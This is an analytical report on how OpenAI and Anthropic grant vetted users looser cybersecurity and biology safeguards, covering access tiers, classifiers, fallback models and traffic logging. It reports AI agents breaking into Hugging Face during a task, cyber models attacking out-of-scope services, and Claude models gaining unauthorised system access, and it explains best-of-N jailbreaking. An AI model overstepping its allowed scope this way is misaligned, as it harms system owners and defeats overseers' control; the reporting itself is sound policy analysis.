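OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage, whether from misuse or misalignment". Vetting is meant to prevent misuse by customers who want to do harm, but it won't prevent misalignment, which here means that the model does something neither its user nor its developer wanted.

In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* adds that the agents had created a message board and left notes on it about vulnerabilities, which helped them get in. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

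An accident of this sort is easier to imagine with a variant that attacks on request. An honest tester might ask it to break into one server, and the agent might break into a neighbouring one to get there faster. In August OpenAI encouraged Daybreak customers to use a review mode in Codex, its programming tool, that checks actions needing special permission before the agent carries them out. It also advised them to run security work away from production systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems the agent may touch, so much of the protection depends on the customer.

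OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, presents the next variant, which was trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. To test it, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment and placed deliberately vulnerable services around it that the model was not allowed to attack. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of scope in 5.51% of runs, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and in none of the runs where it also had safety instructions.

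This is a large improvement on an important problem, and the older figure is alarming for a model that OpenAI was already offering to customers. But OpenAI modelled the test partly on the Hugging Face incident and trained the model for the same kind of restraint, so it may do less well in an unfamiliar network. Because the comparison is with the previous variant, it also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the specialised training and how much from GPT-6 Astra, the newer general model that OpenAI used as the base.

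The two GPT-6 models seem close in skill. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, and an early campaign with it found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Irregular, an outside AI security lab, judged the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model breached the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

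### What customers can use now

The simple division between an unfiltered general model and a specialised one did not last. The table shows the arrangement described on OpenAI's help page at the end of November 2026.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
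| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

On Astra, Blue users get the same safeguards as the general public unless they belong to an organisation with Red approval. This exception no longer applies on the GPT-6.2 models.

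Red has therefore become a higher level of trust as well as a route to a different model. The most likely reason is that the general models have become more dangerous. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity on its internal scale, the Preparedness Framework. Shortly before the August launch, it announced that it could not rule out the top rating, Critical, for its next model, Astra. Astra came out in September and GPT-6 Cyber in November, both rated Critical. If a general model is about as good at hacking as the specialised one, it makes little sense to vet people less strictly for access to the general model without its filters.

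Riley reports that OpenAI is giving more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Blue. Going by the help page, many of them will still be subject to Astra's ordinary safeguards.

### Getting in and staying in

OpenAI controls access with identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, which are formal statements that the customer's work is authorised. In April it said it wanted clear, objective criteria and strong know-your-customer checks. It planned to automate them over time because it did not think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. In practice, OpenAI still uses discretion, and its help page says the factors it weighs include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. Applicants may have to describe their organisation's security capabilities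 and planned work, and a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Red is for businesses, although a few individuals may have it as an exception. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but for now only a selected group has GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes this limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

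A stolen account would let an intruder bypass this vetting, so OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login, by September 1, 2026. Under the May rules, organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. For GPT-6 Cyber, the developer service also accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered, so a thief with a customer's password or software key would still have to send requests through the customer's network.

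Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. In the Codex app, the user must then switch it on too. This is a sensible precaution, since an employee writing an ordinary web page doesn't need a model that will also carry out attacks on websites.

Daybreak customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access, relay other people's requests or build the model into products for outsiders. The reseller in Anthropic's case study would have broken these terms. But OpenAI has a separate partner programme for work with outsiders. Axios reported in August that companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike could put the models into security products and managed services. In those cases, OpenAI relies partly on the companies to know who their customers are.

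Monitoring requires data, and OpenAI warned in April that permissive models might not be available with zero data retention, especially through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using the model and why. Daybreak approval still doesn't include zero data retention. Customers who already have it and want GPT-6 Cyber must first set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. OpenAI has become more relaxed about other platforms, and Amazon's Bedrock service now carries both Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber.

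The vetting has gone wrong at least once. Over the summer, OpenAI told some individual Blue users in its troubleshooting guide that it had corrected a technical fault in verification and removed their access. It apologised for the error and said they could reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. Presumably the faulty check had approved people it should have rejected. According to the guide, applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could neither overrule nor explain a result. These rules are harsh on anyone rejected by mistake, even though the scheme is meant to avoid arbitrary decisions.

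### Defenders' complaints and OpenAI's answer

Security researchers have complained about refusals since before the April launch. At that time, some of OpenAI's partners said that earlier GPT models sometimes refused to answer dual-use questions, and Axios reported in August that many defenders were still seeing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. GPT-5.5-Cyber was supposed to help, but its users also ran into persistent refusals. Its score of 57.3% may explain this, because a tester who uses a model for a long piece of work will soon reach a step it declines.

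OpenAI concedes that its filters can block legitimate work. Its main response has been to train each new variant to refuse less, and it has also removed or loosened the filters for approved customers. It has not promised to end refusals, and even Red customers may see a security warning. OpenAI asks them to report wrongly blocked requests with a short description of the task, leaving out secrets and the targets of any exploit. It has also announced $1 billion in Daybreak credits to help defenders with the cost.

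This approach works best for people at established companies. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in other people's software with the owners' permission can apply for Blue and buy a security key, but on GPT-6.2 Astra she would still get the same safeguards as someone who had never applied.

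## Claude Fable and Mythos: one model with different safeguards by user

In OpenAI's tests, removing the filters from its general model hardly changed how often that model would help with an attack, which may be why OpenAI trained a separate model for security researchers. Anthropic instead uses the same weights for Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos, which is for vetted organisations. In version 5.2, they also have the same price. Fable has extra classifiers, and when they flag a request about hacking or biology, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead.

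### From exemptions to two products

Anthropic was already making exceptions of this kind in May 2025. Its classifiers blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it made exemptions for some customers whose business required them. Anthropic also hired outside firms to watch black markets for stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. It was particularly interested in keys from exempted organisations, which would give buyers the same exemption.

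In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public with any safeguards it then had. It gave the model to a limited group of security teams and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months later. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together on June 9.

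The difference between Fable and Mythos was a set of new classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a whole subject, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks probably can't be ruled out, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use them on a large scale.

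Anthropic can lift each set of safeguards separately. At launch, Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. It now takes applications from biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. These arrangements resemble GRAM's capability profiles, except that all the knowledge stays in the weights and no profile needs special training.

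Lifting the filters achieved little with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might achieve little with Claude too. Anthropic's launch tests suggest otherwise. Fable made no progress on offensive security tasks when the classifiers were blocking its answers, while Anthropic described Mythos as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. So most of the restriction seems to come from the classifiers. But these were controlled tests, and Sol also did well in a controlled test. Anthropic's tests don't show how often Mythos would refuse a penetration tester who simply asks for a password stealer.

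The new safeguards blocked a lot of harmless work. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most sessions presumably belong to people who never ask about viruses or exploits, so a virologist could trigger the safeguards every day without noticeably changing that percentage.

Anthropic has since loosened these safeguards, beginning with the biology classifier in August. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with version 5.1, released on September 1, some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Version 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec,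 2026) reports a further 55% drop in blocked requests during early testing, which Anthropic says it achieved without weakening the safeguards. The drop alone can't confirm this, because both more accurate classifiers and looser ones could block fewer requests.

### The export restriction of June 2026

Anthropic had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within a week of the launch, after someone found a jailbreak technique for Fable 5 and the US government responded with export controls. CyberScoop describes these as controls on foreign use, but Anthropic probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

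CyberScoop reported that dozens of security practitioners considered the government's controls misguided, and that experts didn't see Fable 5 as a unique threat. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, pointed out that the same tools help both attackers and defenders. Defenders therefore also lost these tools when the models became unavailable.

By July 1 the models were back. Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption and added another classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations, after the government had approved. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic had been extending Glasswing to about 150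 more organisations in over fifteen countries, so partners abroad were presumably not included when Mythos 5 returned.

The episode shows a weakness of relying on safeguards outside the weights. Fable's restrictions depend on its classifiers, so one working jailbreak was enough for the government to treat the public product as a security problem. Vetted customers also lost access, although they hadn't caused the problem and didn't depend on the failed classifiers. A separate public model that lacked the knowledge would have revealed much less under the same jailbreak.

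On the other hand, Anthropic fixed the problem in about two weeks without retraining the model. A company that discovered dangerous knowledge in a supposedly filtered model would take much longer to fix it. But the 99% figure covers only the technique that caused the problem, and someone may find another.

### Which model answers instead

The fallback model is in effect a limited variant for the public. Anthropic uses existing, weaker models to handle requests on certain subjects from users who aren't vetted, whereas OpenAI trained an extra model to do more for vetted customers. Because the weaker models have their own weights, no prompt can get knowledge out of them that they never learned.

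Which model that is depends on the subject. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Flagged biology request goes to | Flagged hacking request goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Stays with Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |

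Anthropic's help page on Fable doesn't yet cover version 5.2. The arrangement may well be the same, but Anthropic could have moved to a newer fallback.

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, which is part of why the model has a place in this scheme. This is a mild form of weight-level suppression, similar to what Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In its safety report on version 5.1, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests. But Mythos is a stronger model overall, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the missing tasks. Moonshot's test was more informative because it compared Kimi with an unrestricted version of the same model.

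Anthropic evidently doesn't think the omission is enough, because it still redirects requests for exploits from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The overlap between programming and hacking may again be the reason.

For users, a fallback is less disruptive than a refusal, but it has some awkward effects:

- After a switch, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user changes it back. The original question is still in the conversation, so it may trigger another switch.
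- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. A security engineer can trigger a fallback by attaching a log file that contains attack code.
- Developers who use the model through their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request simply stops.
- Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including biology requests, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for blocked hacking requests, where it makes more mistakes. A biologist can therefore pay for a refusal.

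Anthropic has also started using what it calls account trust signals in the safeguards on its Opus models. It doesn't say what these signals are, but two users who have never applied for special access may already be treated differently.

### When the weaker model is nearly as good

A fallback protects the public only if the fallback model is clearly worse at the dangerous task. Anthropic's figures for version 5.2 show how small the difference between two of its models can be. In one test, the model has 24 hours to design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in developing drugs. The other two tests are about hacking. The Opus 5.5 figures are for the model without its safeguards.

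| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing protein binders | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Hacking scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |

If Opus 5.5 answered the protein questions that Fable 5.2 did not, the public would get answers that score 82.6% instead of 85.1%, a difference too small to offer much protection. By early October, the unrestricted Opus 5.5 also outperformed Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, then its flagship, only to vetted customers on September 1.

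Anthropic seems to have anticipated this. It doesn't use Opus 5.5 as the biology fallback for Fable 5 or 5.1, and it has given Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable's, which send flagged requests to Opus 5. Its stated reason is that Opus 5.5 has become more capable in biology. The relevant comparison for the public is therefore between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5, but the published table has no protein score for Opus 5.

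A single test can also make two models look closer in ability than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an exercise from Anthropic's safety report in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on a long biology project. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. None of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the estimates suggest that the stronger model's advantage grows on long projects, which are also where a serious attacker would want help.

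The weaker the fallback model, the more capability both attackers and legitimate users, such as drug designers, lose when their requests are sent to it. Better classifiers can reduce the loss to legitimate users by sending fewer harmless requests to the fallback, and they already seem to do so on some scientific work. In a test of scientific tasks carried out by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, while Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%.

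As models improve, Anthropic has to keep an old model in service as the fallback or put classifiers on each new one, and it is doing both. The old model may eventually stop being a sensible fallback, because customers will compare its answers with those from other companies' models.

### Three tiers for security work

Security professionals who can't work with these restrictions can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three. Each level includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and recent Opus and Sonnet models, and the level determines how far Anthropic relaxes their cybersecurity safeguards.

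| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
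| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The independent researcher, who gets little from OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, can do more with Anthropic's Mythos. She can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. If approved, she can use Mythos to confirm the flaws she finds in other people's software. Only organisations can get the tier that covers writing exploits.

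Specialized Access is for a few teams that test things like flight systems and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government, and applicants must show what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators are defending their systems, which Defense Access is meant to cover.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, overwhelming a service with traffic, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though people can mostly avoid this rule by not stating their intent. The biology safeguards stay on as well.

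Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and new API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will also require phishing-resistant login, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it already has phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection.

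### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a six-person company tests other companies' networks for a living and uses Claude on a Team plan. That plan allows only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. To get access that does, the company has to open a developer account or move to an Enterprise plan, and then apply from that account.

An administrator fills in the application with the company's legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, the company must also prove that it does red team work. The quickest way is to provide one recognised credential in the company's own name, such as a testing accreditation, membership of an international association of incident response teams, or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

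Our firm has none of these, so it uses the route for smaller companies. It needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last twelve months

A firm can use a page on its own website to describe its services, but a LinkedIn profile usually won't count as evidence. A new firm, or one with only one certified tester, can't qualify this way. It might do better to find a software flaw and get its name into the catalogue.

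The firm can't change the form after submitting it. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits for the rest. If Anthropic turns it down, it can try again after seven days with better evidence. OpenAI is much stricter, since applicants who fail its verification can't retry or appeal.

If Anthropic approves the firm and the firm uses a developer account, its administrator sets up a separate workspace, adds the testers named in the application and turns off API keys there. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 people. A larger organisation that went over the limit would lose access in all its workspaces until it removed someone.

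The firm still can't use Mythos for a client, because its approval covers only independent research and work on its own systems. To use the model for client testing, which is its whole business, the firm must register that testing as a managed service, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. Its staff must operate the model and check the results, and the client may receive only the finished report. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm can apply once it has been approved for any tier, so the two reviews may overlap.

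If the firm later wants to sell a tool that clients run themselves, it needs another approval. Anthropic currently accepts such products only for defensive work, and only if clients can't see the model's raw output or direct the model, so a tool that lets them type their own requests isn't eligible. Any customer who serves outsiders without approval risks removal.

The process seems proportionate for a small company, and an established tester would probably already have the evidence it requires. This evidence shows that the firm exists and knows its trade, but it can't show what an employee will do next month. The firm itself vouches for its background checks, and the contract it submits is for a past job. When a tester later asks Mythos to break into a server, the text of the request won't show whether the server's owner agreed.

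### Why Anthropic wants to keep the traffic

Anthropic addresses this problem with a 30-day log. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this logging rule also applies when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, so the rule affected only organisations with zero data retention.

One attack that shows up only across many requests is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt and hopes that one gets through. Suppose a classifier stops each attempt with a probability of 99%, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

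1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent, and one success won't complete a serious attack. But a classifier with an excellent score can still fail against a patient attacker, and 300 near-identical prompts are easy to spot in a log.

The log is even more important for vetted accounts, because Anthropic has relaxed the classifiers on them and would block fewer requests from a criminal who stole a tester's login. A sudden change in what the account asks for may be the first sign of the theft. Anthropic reports that attackers have stolen business customers' credentials to misuse its models, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring.

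The log can also reveal misbehaviour by the model itself. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can look at one when, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and each viewing leaves a record they can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise, and it has promised not to train models on the data.

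Many customers objected anyway. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data conflicted with privacy rules. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raises the concern that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility" into what companies do.

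These are reasonable objections. A law firm has duties to its clients about who may read their papers, and a promise from Anthropic doesn't satisfy those duties. Some affected organisations, such as hospitals and banks, are also among those that would gain the most from better security tools.

### Storage in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic relented on September 1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks. The customer stores its traffic in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of that traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. The customer's own staff receive and investigate any alerts, so no one at Anthropic has to read the traffic.

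Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The customer also has to find people to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes.

This should work well when an outsider steals a bank's login, because the bank and Anthropic both want to catch the thief. It is less convincing when the customer is the one misusing the model, since a company secretly relaying requests for others would receive the alerts about its own conduct. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which presumably keeps most such companies out, but then the protection again depends on vetting. It is also unclear how well the software would recognise an attack spread across several customers who each keep their own records.

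The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August that lets customers keep the data on their own infrastructure. This appears to be the Private Safety Processing that some GPT-6 Cyber customers have to set up.

Anthropic's new system was still not generally available when version 5.2 came out in November. In the meantime, eligible companies can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, and those in the Cyber Verification Program that already have such an arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2. So some customers currently have the loosest cybersecurity safeguards and no stored traffic to review. They are probably large, well-known companies that Anthropic has good reason to trust. But Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because it believed that checking each request separately was not enough, and it still relies mostly on those checks for these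 customers.

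## Vetted access for biology research at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic gave security teams access to Mythos 5, its best model, on the day it came out, June 9, 2026, but did not announce that it had enrolled its first life scientists until late August. OpenAI had launched GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model, for vetted organisations in April. It also runs a separate scheme that gives vetted organisations access to its general models for biology research.

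### Biology on Fable before the access programme

When Fable 5 came out, it passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. The next day, The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) reported that even simple questions were affected. Anthropic later explained that it had done this on purpose, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody, including people with no interest in biology.

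Anthropic gave two examples of how hard it is to separate good biology from bad. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic also pointed to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is a good reason for caution, but it also complicates any vetting scheme, because a state can set up a respectable laboratory to apply for access.

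The new classifier Anthropic introduced in August mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a consultancy for life-science companies, reports that fallbacks across all subjects fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service, but by only 7% on the platform developers use to connect their own software. Presumably developers had been triggering the biology classifier much less often before the change.

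Later that month Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide. The head of an academic or non-profit laboratory could register and add the rest of the group. Biologists and chemists could sign up too, but the company said they would still be limited to its Opus models.

At first this may not have disadvantaged them much. In a general test of scientific work by AI agents, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a small difference given the margin of error. But Fable 5.1, released on September 1, scored 52.6%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

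Protein design shows more directly what biologists were missing. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to attach to 12 targets, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly half of them worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. For one target, a surface protein of the Nipah virus, the model's best design attached about ten times more tightly than the best competition entries aimed at the same site, though an entry aimed at another part of the protein was about as good as Anthropic's. Molecular design is one of the subjects that Fable passes to a weaker model. The trade publication R&D World had called this "the catch" for its readers in June, when the drug-design results in Anthropic's launch announcement came from a model they couldn't get.

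Fallbacks can also spoil an analysis without stopping it. If a laboratory runs 500 protein sequences through Fable and the classifier flags 60 of them, the results come from two models. Anthropic labels each answer with the model that wrote it, and users can set flagged conversations to pause instead of switching models. IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to record which model answered each request.

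### A vaccine laboratory applies to OpenAI

For example, a university laboratory of twelve people might be designing a vaccine against Nipah, a bat-borne virus that kills a large share of the people it infects. The group works with single proteins and never handles the live virus.

OpenAI has had strong biology safeguards since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it rated High for biology on its internal risk scale. To use the company's general models for its research, the laboratory would apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a scheme for organisations, so the university would be the customer. The person applying has to prove who they are, that they belong to the university and that they may apply on its behalf. The research also has to fit the institution's mission, a requirement that a university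 can meet more easily than a software company new to virology.

OpenAI's broad list of acceptable uses includes vaccine development, public-health work, supervised teaching and assessing life-science companies for investors. But the university may use the models only for the activities in its own approved application, so the head of the laboratory would be wise to describe next year's experiments there as well as this year's.

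The security requirements are probably harder to meet. OpenAI asks the applicant to attest to three things:

- policies on misconduct and channels for reporting it
- basic controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme

A large drug company is likely to have someone in this role already, but a university laboratory would probably have to borrow someone from the biosafety or computer security office. The university must also cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider brings a claim over misuse of the university's access, unless the university is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. Few heads of laboratories could sign such an agreement without the university's lawyers.

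OpenAI's terms don't list what the models will still refuse after approval, so the laboratory would have to find out by using the models. The scheme looks similar to Daybreak Blue, which made almost no difference to the most advanced hacking requests, and the same could happen with virology.

If the general models were not enough, the university could separately request GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI calls a reasoning model built for life sciences research. On the application page for the general models, OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind as part of its most capable range for biology. In May, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners with approved missions in public health or biodefence.

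OpenAI launched the Rosalind Biodefense programme at the same time. It offers free use of GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's developer service for defensive projects, such as vaccines and treatments, disease surveillance and models of how outbreaks spread. A Nipah vaccine would be a strong candidate. Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated groups and small or medium-sized companies anywhere in the world can apply.

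According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the laboratory would have to explain who is involved, what they will do, why AI is useful for the work and what success would look like. It would also have to submit a budget showing what it could achieve at different funding levels. The form also has sections on biosecurity, access controls and the team's readiness.

OpenAI favours projects with a clear plan for sharing their results, and expects teams to license or distribute their work for the greatest public benefit. This makes sense for a vaccine candidate or an outbreak model, but sharing is riskier for Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous ones. A full description of what its system detects would help someone get a dangerous order past it.

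OpenAI says it receives too many applications to give detailed feedback on the ones it rejects. If it turns the laboratory down, the laboratory can submit a revised proposal but has to guess what was wrong with the first one.

### The same laboratory at Anthropic

Anthropic offers vetted access for biology research through its Life Sciences Verification Program. In September the programme was still invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations, R&D World reported. On November 9 Anthropic invited organisations in biomedical research to apply to the programme, which it said it had recently expanded.

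So our laboratory might have had to wait five months after Fable 5 launched before it could apply. In June, Anthropic said a trusted-access programme would open "in the coming weeks", though Axios reported at the time that the company had no clear timeline for giving vetted users wider access to Mythos 5.

The programme also seems to loosen safeguards less than Anthropic first planned. The Tech Outlook reported in June that a small number of researchers would get the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. Anthropic now describes "a refined set of safeguards more permissive for biology-related work". IntuitionLabs, citing Anthropic's documentation, says Mythos 5.1 still runs classifiers for the same categories as Fable 5. The laboratory can therefore expect help with designing proteins that attach to Nipah, but presumably not with every question about how the virus could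 spread more easily. Safeguards on other subjects, such as hacking, stay the same.

This is probably better than removing the safeguards completely. Few vaccine researchers need help with the most dangerous experiments, and a thief who stole a researcher's login would still run into some blocks. But even approved scientists may have their work interrupted, and they can't know in advance where.

The programme covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. This matters more now that Anthropic has put biology classifiers on Opus 5.5, because an unvetted biologist who uses that model instead of Fable can also have her questions redirected.

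### Who watches the vetted users

OpenAI makes customers responsible for much of the monitoring for misuse. The person named in the application must monitor how the organisation uses its access, and the organisation must report any suspected misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can then demand more documents, add conditions, or suspend access without a refund.

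Involving the institution makes sense because it knows things OpenAI can't see, such as whether a student has stopped turning up or whether anyone approved an experiment. But OpenAI's terms don't require the monitor to be independent of the researchers. In a small laboratory, the head might name herself as monitor, although she is the person best placed to misuse the model. A computer security officer would be more independent but might not recognise a worrying question about viral proteins. The 24-hour limit starts only when someone becomes suspicious.

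Anthropic does more of the monitoring itself, through its 30-day log. It exempts some security customers from the log but mentions no such exception for life scientists. A drug company may not want to store its unpublished designs on another company's servers. Once customers can keep the records in their own cloud and investigate the alerts themselves, the arrangement will be closer to OpenAI's.

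### Approving a person, a team, an institution or a project

Scientists change jobs often, and their projects change when experiments fail, so an approval that was sensible when granted may be out of date within a year. The problems this causes depend on what the company approved.

| Who or what has approval | When a researcher leaves | When the work changes |
|---|---|---|
| A person | She may take her access to a new employer, and her successor has to apply from the beginning | The provider may never hear about it |
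| A team | The team leader has to remove her, and may add a replacement whom the provider has not checked | The team can carry on, even if the new work is riskier |
| An institution | The institution has to remove her, perhaps from a list of hundreds | Other departments may start using the access for work that no one has reviewed |
| A project | The project keeps its access, whoever is working on it | The approval no longer fits, and the work may have to stop until a new one arrives |

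For its general models, OpenAI approves both an institution and particular work. If a researcher leaves our laboratory, the university should catch this in its regular access reviews. A change in the research is harder to handle. Suppose the group starts working with a high-containment laboratory that grows live Nipah virus, to see which mutations let it escape the antibodies that the vaccine produces. Vaccine developers need to know whether a vaccine will keep working, but the results would also help someone who wanted a virus that could escape it.

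The university must tell OpenAI about any material change to its application, but the terms don't define "material". If the group moved from harmless single proteins to experiments on live virus, a careful laboratory would ask OpenAI and wait for an answer, but a busy one might decide that it was still the same vaccine project. Its questions to the model might hardly look different, and OpenAI would be relying on an approval given for the earlier work.

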